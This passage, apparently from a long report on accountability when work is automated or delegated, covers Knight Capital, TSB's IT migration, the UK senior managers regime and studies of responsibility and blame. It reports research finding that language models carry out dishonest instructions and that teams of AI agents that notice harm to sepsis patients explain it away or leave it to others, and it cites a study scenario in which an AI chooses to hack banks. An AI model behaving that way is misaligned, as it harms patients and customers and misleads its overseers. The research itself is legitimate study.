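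Civil claims have continued separately. In August 2026, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Boeing had accepted liability for that crash in 2021, so the jurors only had to decide the damages, and nobody from the company had to justify the design to them.

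## Trading failures and financial rules that name a responsible person

Financial regulators try to settle in advance who will answer for a failure, whereas investigators of the 737 MAX had to work out after the crashes who should have answered for MCAS. In the United States, the chief executive of any broker that trades directly on an exchange must certify its safeguards every year. In Britain, banks and other financial firms must record which senior manager is responsible for what. Both sets of rules were already in force when computer failures hit the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 and the British bank TSB in 2018.

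### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its software kept trading shares after it had filled its customers' orders. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure step by step. It is the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, settled its case against the company.

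That morning the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight had written new code for its router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Its programmers also reused the yes-or-no setting, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

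Power Peg originally stopped when a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Power Peg bought 100 at a time, the counter would reach 1,000 after ten purchases and the buying would end. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep buying after the order was filled until somebody stopped it.

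Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. On 1 August the other seven worked properly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

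At each step, Knight lacked a procedure that would have made somebody responsible for catching the error:

| When | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Power Peg went out of use but stayed on the servers | A safeguard against old code starting up again |
| 2005 | Programmers moved the counter | A rule requiring them to retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed the eighth server | A check by a second technician |
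| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | The system sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" | Someone whose job was to read them |
| After trading opened at 9:30 | Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up | An automatic cut-off |
| During the 45 minutes | Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading | Guidance on when to disconnect it |

The emails went to a group of employees almost an hour and a half before trading opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read messages of that type when they arrived. Knight had not made anyone responsible for checking them, so the employees who ignored them were not neglecting a duty.

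The senior staff who noticed the growing position were not much better placed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, so anyone watching had to know the figure already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

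The technician who missed the server could easily have become a moral crumple zone, but the SEC focused on the missing procedures and did not name the technician. It found that a written rule requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the event.

### Was cost the cause at Knight?

The SEC's order contains no evidence that Knight had cut staff or rejected a safeguard because of its price. The most obvious missing safeguard was cheap, since a second technician could presumably have compared the eight servers in well under a day. Knight had also paid for similar safeguards elsewhere in the firm. Other groups had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had software that automatically shut down some of its strategies when they exceeded their loss limits.

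Deadline pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. The SEC approved the stock exchange's programme on 3 July, 29 days before it started, and Knight began installing its code five days before the start. A broker that wasn't ready on the first day might have lost orders to competitors. But the order does not describe anyone asking for more time or skipping a test to meet the date, and the deadline cannot explain what Knight left undone in 2003 and 2005.

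Knight also had an expensive warning in October 2011. Staff ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and one trading desk was still using the test data to quote prices when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, even though saving money was reason enough to ask.

The SEC was enforcing a rule about safeguards and did not have to establish why Knight lacked them, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Internal budget papers might show that cost-cutting played a part. On the available record, though, Knight is a fairly strong counterexample to the idea that accountability gaps require cost-cutting, because it had never set up the crucial checks and so does not seem to have removed them to save money.

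### The Market Access Rule

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, usually known as the Market Access Rule, less than two years after the SEC introduced it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give their customers access. Brokers had been letting some customers trade on an exchange under the broker's own identification, an arrangement called sponsored access. DFIN (2026), a company that sells compliance software, explains that some of these customers could place orders without adequate checks.

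Under the rule, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the safeguards. A hedge fund that trades through a broker can run its own checks, but they cannot replace the broker's.

The safeguards have to work before an order reaches the market. They must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication of earlier orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had gone through.

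The broker must also describe its safeguards in writing and review them at least once a year. The chief executive then certifies that they comply with the rule and, according to an SEC guide, that the review has taken place. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, describes regular testing of the safeguards as the basis for this certification in its guidance, *Market Access Rule*. Since Knight's failure, FINRA has also required people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register.

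Complying with the rule is not very expensive. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* summarises an SEC estimate that about 500 firms each spend 160 hours a year on it, at roughly $448 an hour, plus about $20,500 on outside hardware and software, or around $92,000 per firm in total. Knight's loss was about 5,000 times that average, though Knight was much larger than most brokers and would have needed to spend more on compliance.

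### What Knight's certification was worth

Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. He should have certified that Knight's safeguards complied with the rule, but he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report to him that contained a similar error.

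If the certificate had used the correct wording, it would have been untrue. Compliance staff had mostly listed the existing safeguards and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the review could not reveal that a safeguard was missing. Employees also disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate safeguards or just confirm that they existed.

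The list was also incomplete, and the chief executive knew before he signed that staff were still revising it. The desk that lost $7.5 million in October 2011 did not appear on it until July 2012.

So the certificate reflected what nine people sincerely believed but provided almost no evidence about the router. The chief executive had the authority to demand better safeguards but lacked the information that would have shown him they were needed. Certification did help the SEC afterwards, because the defective certificate was one of the violations it found. Certification might also lead a more suspicious chief executive to ask what a review had left out.

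The SEC's order was against the company alone and imposed no penalty on the chief executive. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to examine its safeguards, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss, so the loss probably gave other brokers a stronger reason to check their servers.

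### Named managers in British finance

Britain tries to hold more people responsible than just the chief executive. It introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016 in response to the financial crisis. The regime is run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime aims to reduce harm to consumers and make markets fairer and firms safer through individual accountability.

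A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role. The firm writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, and a bank also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank's payments system fails, the regulator can look up who was in charge of it.

To find that manager at fault, the regulator must show that they did not take the "reasonable steps" required of senior managers to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. A manager who tested a supplier's claims and followed up on the gaps might have done enough, even if the supplier's system later failed.

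The regime's second part covers less senior staff who could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. Under the FCA's rules, these staff include people who approve trading algorithms for use or monitor whether the algorithms comply with the rules. The certificate applies to a person rather than a particular launch, and an honest and competent engineer can still overlook a server, so certification doesn't replace a second check of the installation.

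### TSB's move to a new computer system

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems, which its contract allowed until 2024. In March 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell offered to buy TSB. The offer announcement to investors included a forecast of savings, by the third full year after the takeover, from moving TSB onto Sabadell's own banking platform. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) against TSB's chief information officer records that Sabadell bought TSB partly for the financial return from this move. Sabadell therefore counted on the savings before anyone had built the British version of the platform.

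TSB's case is only loosely comparable to budget substitution, because TSB planned to save money by changing computer systems, and there was no suggestion that software would replace the people who checked decisions. The case is more useful as a test of naming a responsible manager. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for designing and managing the move to the new platform, and for the relationship with SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that was building the platform and would run it. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make its systems unstable.

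SABIS used 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work. In October 2017 a report to the board warned that TSB still could not understand the risks in everything SABIS would provide. The services that had already moved, including the mobile app and cash machines, had all run into problems. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could manage the rest.

TSB had planned to switch in November 2017 but postponed when it became clear the platform would not be ready. It publicly announced a new target of early 2018 almost a month before its board approved a revised plan, which soon fell behind too. In January 2018 TSB's risk staff warned that an April date would mean departing from three of the plan's 15 principles for keeping the move safe.

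On 4 April, SABIS asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the next day, when SABIS told Abarca in a letter that it was confident in the platform. Some tests were still unfinished, and all but one of the confirmations, counting SABIS's own, came with outstanding tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he wrote one paragraph telling the board that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

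The board received this paragraph in a 972-page memorandum but did not receive the letter from SABIS. TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, after which returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

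TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. In December 2022 the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620. It started with 15% of his annual income of about £777,000 and took off 30% because he agreed to settle, which left a fine equal to between five and six weeks of that income.

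### Whether TSB's named manager had real control

Abarca had far more control than the operators in Elish's examples. He chaired the committee that oversaw delivery of the move, and the PRA credited him with an important part in the decision to postpone it in 2017. He could have questioned the letter from SABIS, and he knew that some tests were unfinished.

He had authority but limited information. TSB depended on SABIS to supervise the other suppliers, and SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not see enough of the risks those suppliers posed. The PRA did not accept this as an excuse. It wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and it expects them to use their power to demand the information they lack.

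Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in 2015, which raises the tension Thompson described between inside knowledge and independence. Few people probably understood SABIS better, but a former chief executive may find it hard to doubt the company's assurances. The PRA made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness, so any effect of his earlier job on his judgement is a guess.

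Others could have stopped the move too. Abarca shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, and TSB's board accepted his paragraph without seeing the letter behind it. The heads of the bank's other business areas signed identically worded statements that their own areas were ready. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings had contributed significantly to the disruption. The direct technical causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA did not establish that firmer questions to SABIS would have exposed them. The record supports holding Abarca responsible for what he failed to check, but not for the whole failure.

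TSB also seems to have been willing to pay for checks. It had separate risk and audit teams, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the programme. There is stronger evidence of time pressure, since the bank dropped parts of its testing plan to keep to its schedule. Sabadell's promised savings may have been one reason for the hurry, but the PRA did not find that they were. The PRA accepted that TSB and Abarca had always intended to wait until the bank was ready.

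At Knight, nobody was responsible for the missing checks. TSB had formally made one person responsible for the risk, and he had real power, but the failure still happened. Because he was named, he had to explain his decisions to a regulator and faced a penalty for them, which did not happen to anyone at Knight.

### Few penalties and a lot of paperwork

The fine on Abarca was the first decision against a senior manager for failing to take reasonable steps, according to Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023). It came seven years after the regime began. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, cites FCA figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people covered by the regime in April 2022. Macfarlanes expected more fines within one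 to two years, but an investigation can close without a penalty.

Defenders of the regime can reply that it should change behaviour before anyone pays a fine, as Bovens noted of accountability in general. A manager whose statement of responsibilities covers the payments system has a personal reason to ask whether anyone has tested the backup. If enough managers ask, there will be fewer failures and therefore few cases to bring.

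But weak enforcement would also produce few fines. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare failures at similar firms with and without named managers, or at the same firms before and after 2016, while allowing for other changes after the crisis.

Much of the evaluation relies instead on the opinions of people who work with the regime. HM Treasury's 2025 consultation drew 58 responses from banks, insurers, trade bodies, consumer representatives and others. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* reports industry feedback that the regime is broadly effective but that parts of it are needlessly burdensome. Firms know best how the rules affect their own staff, but they pay for compliance, so their complaints about its cost deserve some caution. Their view that the regime broadly works is more persuasive because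 it goes against their financial interest.

Certification attracted the harshest criticism. Large firms told the Treasury that they had to make thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority defended certification, saying it reinforces accountability below senior managers. They worried that standards would become inconsistent without it, particularly in smaller firms.

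Managers who may one day have to prove that they took reasonable steps also have a reason to collect documents as a defence, whether or not the documents contain useful information. The confirmations that SABIS gathered within a day seem to be an example. TSB kept the resulting letter in its assurance file as evidence, although it showed only that SABIS had said it was ready. The regime's defenders can point out that TSB's managers did postpone the first date when they could see that the bank wasn't prepared, but nobody can say whether they would have done so without the regime.

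### Halving the burden

The British government, the FCA and the PRA now aim to cut the regime's regulatory burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability strong. The regulators published a first set of changes in April 2026, most of which took effect on 24 April, according to the FCA's *PS26/6*. The changes affect areas including criminal record checks, statements of responsibilities, certification and temporary cover for absent managers. They also affect the category of senior role that Abarca held, which is for executives who run an area of the business but have no other senior function under the regime.

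Larger changes need an act of Parliament, and HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that the government brought forward the legislation in May 2026. The legislation would remove the certification requirement, including annual renewal, from statute and let the regulators decide what replaces it. The detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities would also move from statute to the regulators' rules. For some senior roles, firms would assess candidates themselves and notify the regulator instead of seeking approval in advance. The people appointed would still be senior managers with the same duties.

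Some respondents to the consultation warned that cutting too many senior roles could create accountability gaps, especially in complex or international firms, or leave the remaining managers with too much to answer for. Others feared that regulators would lose an independent view of appointments, and that a parent company might push an unsuitable person into a job. The government replied that the regulators would keep their powers to make rules and intervene, and that it would time the end of statutory certification to avoid a gap.

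As in the savings plans described earlier, the government and regulators have set a target for the reduction before deciding what will replace the checks. The case for this reform is stronger than the comparison suggests, because the Treasury can point to ten years of experience and to many firms that found the certificates useless. If a check has already become a formality, removing it loses little. The risk is that a few assessments, among thousands of pointless ones, made a manager look properly at someone's work, and nobody could tell from the consultation how many did.

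### What the regime requires for AI

British financial regulators have not written separate accountability rules for AI. The FCA says the senior manager in charge of an area is responsible for "any use of AI" in it, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that the regulators have rejected a dedicated senior manager for AI, and that attention is likely to fall on whoever runs a firm's operations and technology. The two managers could be different people. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses mortgages, for example, the head of lending uses the system but the head of operations may control it. The bank's statements of responsibilities would need to make clear which of them answers for the refusals.

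In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee's main request to the FCA was for practical guidance, by the end of 2026, on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on how much assurance senior managers need before they can be considered to have done their job if AI causes harm.

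In July the FCA published *The Mills Review*, which it had commissioned on AI in retail finance. The review found that the existing framework "remains sound", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. Freshfields (2026) notes that the review also predicted growing pressure on the senior managers' regime as AI moves from helping staff to acting for firms and customers. Its foreword went further, suggesting that full autonomy was unlikely to fit the current rules or what the British public would accept. These views are compatible, because a rule based on whether a manager took reasonable steps can apply to any technology but becomes harder to apply when nobody knows which steps would have worked.

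In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) offered examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's work with firms, to help them apply the existing rules. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought it did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Examples are easier than detailed rules to update as the technology changes, but they give managers less certainty beforehand about whether a particular check will be enough.

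The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November and set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or use AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms using agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations. A bank therefore knows whom the regulator will question if an agent moves customers' money wrongly. The manager still has to judge what counts as a reasonable step when the agent may take thousands of actions a day. The TSB case suggests that the PRA would be unlikely to accept a letter from the agent's supplier expressing confidence in its own product.

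## Experiments on shared responsibility and blame

Britain's rules for senior managers are based on the assumption that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for something. Experimenters can test this by randomly giving some people a duty of their own and others a shared one, then comparing what they do. An enforcement case such as TSB's doesn't allow that comparison, because nobody can observe how the bank's move to its new computer system would have gone without a named manager. In other experiments, researchers describe an accident to members of the public and ask whom they blame, which is relevant to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

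### When other people could also act

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students sit alone in a room and discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings, and one of them began to choke and ask for help, as if having a seizure. According to tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026), 85% of the students intervened when they thought no one else could hear the victim, but only 31% did when they thought four others could. Darley and Latané attributed the difference to what they called diffusion of responsibility.

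The 31% is the chance that one particular person helps. If five real people had been listening, and each had independently had a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. So the victim might have been no better or worse off with five listeners than with one. Similarly, an office that adds four people to share one reviewer's duty could pay five salaries and get no more protection than one reviewer would provide.

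Rachel Manning and colleagues showed in 2007 that the evidence does not support the newspaper story that prompted this research, in which 38 witnesses watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and did nothing. The laboratory effect has held up better. Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants in 2011 and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average, and by less in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present. This is compatible with Darley and Latané's result, because a larger group can be more likely to include someone who helps even if each person in it is less likely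 to help.

Checking benefit decisions is more like watching a screen for hours than responding to an emergency. People also put less effort into dull tasks when they share them. In an experiment by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski (1989), people watched for brief flashes on a computer screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

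A person who reviews software shares responsibility for the task with it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to steer, report their position at points on a map, and press a button when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

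The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though gauges on the same screen contradicted them. Yet across all 100 events, students with the aid did slightly better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84. A manager who looked only at the total would rightly conclude that the aid was working, but would not see how often students failed to catch its mistakes.

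Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (correlation 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). This fits diffusion of responsibility, although students who had relied on the aid for other reasons may have explained their reliance this way afterwards.

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. However, the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so two people who were free to concentrate might have done better. Telling students that they must check the aid's instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, also made no significant difference. Organizations commonly rely on a similar safeguard, a written rule that staff must verify every recommendation. Explaining how people come to over-rely on such aids reduced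 the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

### Having to justify the result

In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people have to answer for therefore seems important. A reviewer who must justify the length of her queue, rather than her accuracy, has a reason to agree with the machine without checking it.

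Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their flying. But pilots in either group who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and it may just mean that careful pilots feel accountable.

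A smaller experiment with students supports the result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers had made them accountable. Together, these experiments are moderate evidence that people check a machine more carefully when they expect to justify the result. They give less reason to expect that accountability would improve the work of staff who already check carefully.

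Holding people accountable also does little good when they have nothing to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. The last flight crashed whatever they chose.

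People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, but they did not hold the drone's developer any more responsible. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The people with a single option also made the best decisions on the earlier flights, because the one remaining action was always correct. Faas and colleagues point out that this raises the question of whether a person should be there at all. If an employer keeps someone in that position for the sake of appearances, that person is nominally responsible but, reasonably, does not feel responsible.

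### Handing a decision to someone else

People sometimes hand a decision to someone else to avoid answering for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich, who played for money in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for A and player B and one each for the other two. A could also let B choose the division. Afterwards, one of the other two players could spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group.

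| How the unfair division came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| A let B decide, and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| A chose it, in a version with a die instead of B | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| A let the die decide, and it came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

When A delegated to B, most of the punishment moved to B and the total hardly changed. When A delegated to the die, A still took most of the punishment, but the total fell by about a quarter. The losing players could not punish the die, and they only partly made up for that by punishing A.

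Students in A's position delegated more often when they could be punished. Only 17% delegated to B when punishment was impossible, compared with 56% when it was possible. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five. The unfair division occurred in 39% of groups when A could delegate and 38% when A could not, so the losing players were no worse off on average. The experiment shows that people delegate to avoid blame and that this works, but not that it leads to more harm.

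*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes a similar experiment with artificial agents. People judged delegating to a machine and delegating to a person the same way when the outcome was good. But the results suggest that people who delegated to a machine escaped punishment for bad outcomes more easily than those who delegated to another human. If that holds in companies, a manager with an unpopular decision to make has a reason to automate it even if doing so saves no money.

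Delegating to a machine can also make people less honest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature*) describes experiments in which people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three quarters were when they had to write explicit rules for a program to follow. When they only had to set the program's goal, between accuracy and profit, no more than 16% were honest.

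People cheated more when they did not have to describe the cheating explicitly. The Dutch business case for fraud control put officials in a similar position, because a recovery target can lead to false accusations even if nobody asks for them.

Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest written instructions. Specific prohibitions made the models comply less often but usually did not stop them completely. Newer models may refuse more often. But an employee who will not falsify a record is a check on the manager, and a business case for replacing that employee is unlikely to include the loss of that check.

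### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also neglect shared duties. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents could get more done than a single agent while behaving less responsibly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five of Anthropic's Claude models to investigate why.

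In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They couldn't do both, because reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

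In some runs a single agent did the whole job, while in others a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. All nine agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's, which means the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with two other models but five points or less with the remaining two.

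For each run, the researchers then recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Some agents that noticed the harm explained it away, ignored it or left it to another agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared the scores before and after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing. Before the adjustment, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, averaged across the models. Afterwards the difference was 3.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The three behaviours therefore accounted for about 84% of the gap.

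That percentage is uncertain. The researchers did not assign testing at random, so something else, such as better planning, may have led to both more testing and safer programs. The language model that classified the agents' behaviour also had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs, even though it had to support its judgements with quotations. The result held only partly in a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap in that task ranged from three to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of it with only one of the five models.

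### Why a safety lead helped

The researchers tried several ways of making the teams behave more like a single agent. On the sepsis task the results were as follows:

| Change to the team | What the agents could or had to do | Did it close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Discuss problems with one another | Partly, with two models |
| Review | Get another agent's approval for each part | No |
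| Safety review | The same, but the reviewer also considered the safety of the whole program | No |
| Everyone responsible | Each coder had to fix any safety problem it saw, in any part | No |
| Manager responsible | Coders had to report safety problems to the manager, who decided what to do | No |
| Safety lead | One coder answered for the safety of the whole program and could change any part | With three of the five models |
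| Safety lead and safety document | The same, and the manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone | With all five |

A group chat lets agents discuss a problem, but each agent still has the same small part of the job, and talking did not reliably make anyone responsible for fixing the harm. Adjusting for testing alone removed only about a quarter of the gap between teams and single agents, while adjusting for both testing and attempts to fix the harm removed more than half. A reviewer can send back one part but cannot repair a fault in how the parts fit together, which is probably why mutual critique failed even when reviewers were told to consider the whole program.

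The most informative comparison is between the safety lead and the arrangement in which everyone was responsible, because it is close to a direct test of whether it is better to name one responsible party. In both, the duty covered the whole program and came with permission to change any part of it. The main difference was whether one agent or all eight had the duty, and it was much more effective when one agent had it.

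Making one agent responsible was not enough by itself, though. A manager given that responsibility could not edit the program and relied on coders to report problems that they often had not looked for. Like Michael Teal at Boeing, it had authority but too little information. The safety lead could both find faults and correct them.

The safety document worked differently. It seems to have made each coder more cautious about its own part, but it did not lead agents to test the program more often. This difference may be why the two measures were most reliable together.

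The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams' proposals received lower ethics ratings than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' ratings above the single agent's. Another language model rated the proposals, so this is weaker evidence than a count of missed patients.

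None of the agents faced a penalty, and nobody questioned the safety lead afterwards, so it was not accountable in Bovens's sense. It helped because it had a clear job and the power to do it. Naming an owner may therefore help somewhat even without any threat of punishment. However, a human owner also has a career to protect and might respond by collecting reassuring documents, as managers at TSB did.

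### Whom people blame after an accident

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) described hypothetical crashes to people in the United States. In the cars of most interest, a human and a machine shared the driving, one as the main driver and the other as a backup meant to correct mistakes. In the crucial version, the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian, the backup failed to step in, and the pedestrian died.

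Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and had caused it, on a 100-point scale. In the first study, 786 people each rated one of four kinds of car, two of which had both a human and a machine driver. In the second, 382 people rated cars with one human and one machine driver. In both studies, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. The difference fell to about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles instead, and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. Participants rated the human higher each time, but the difference was smallest in the sample that best represented the public, so the experiments do not support a claim that people generally blame the human much more.

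The machine also got less blame when a human was involved. A fully automated car received a blame score of 75.6 for hitting the pedestrian. For the same mistake, the machine scored 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising it and 48.5 when a human was driving and the machine was the backup. About half the time, participants were rating the company that made the car rather than the car itself. Keeping a person beside an automated system might therefore protect the company from blame, whether or not that person can do anything useful.

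When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether human or machine. This is reassuring, but the experiment differs from Elish's cases. The human in the crucial version could have swerved and did not, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not see that the valves were closed. Awad and colleagues found that people blame a machine less when a human has also failed. They did not test whether people blame a human who had no real chance to prevent the harm, and it is this blame that makes a moral crumple zone unfair.

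In other experiments, people put more blame on the machine. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes in which either a human or a machine was driving alone, and they blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites another experiment in which people put more blame on both the automation and its designers, and thought victims deserved more compensation, than if a human had caused an equally severe crash.

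These results conflict less than they seem to, because a machine driving alone leaves no human in the car to blame. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and that the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. If so, who gets the blame depends partly on who else is involved, and a company has some influence over that when it decides whom to station next to its software.

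Blame also depends on who chose the harmful method. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which one party asked the other to make money, and the other decided, without being told to, to hack into banks. Participants blamed the hacker more than the party who had set the goal, whether the hacker was the human or the AI. A manager who gives an AI agent a sales target without asking how it plans to meet it could therefore receive less blame than the agent if it chooses a harmful method.

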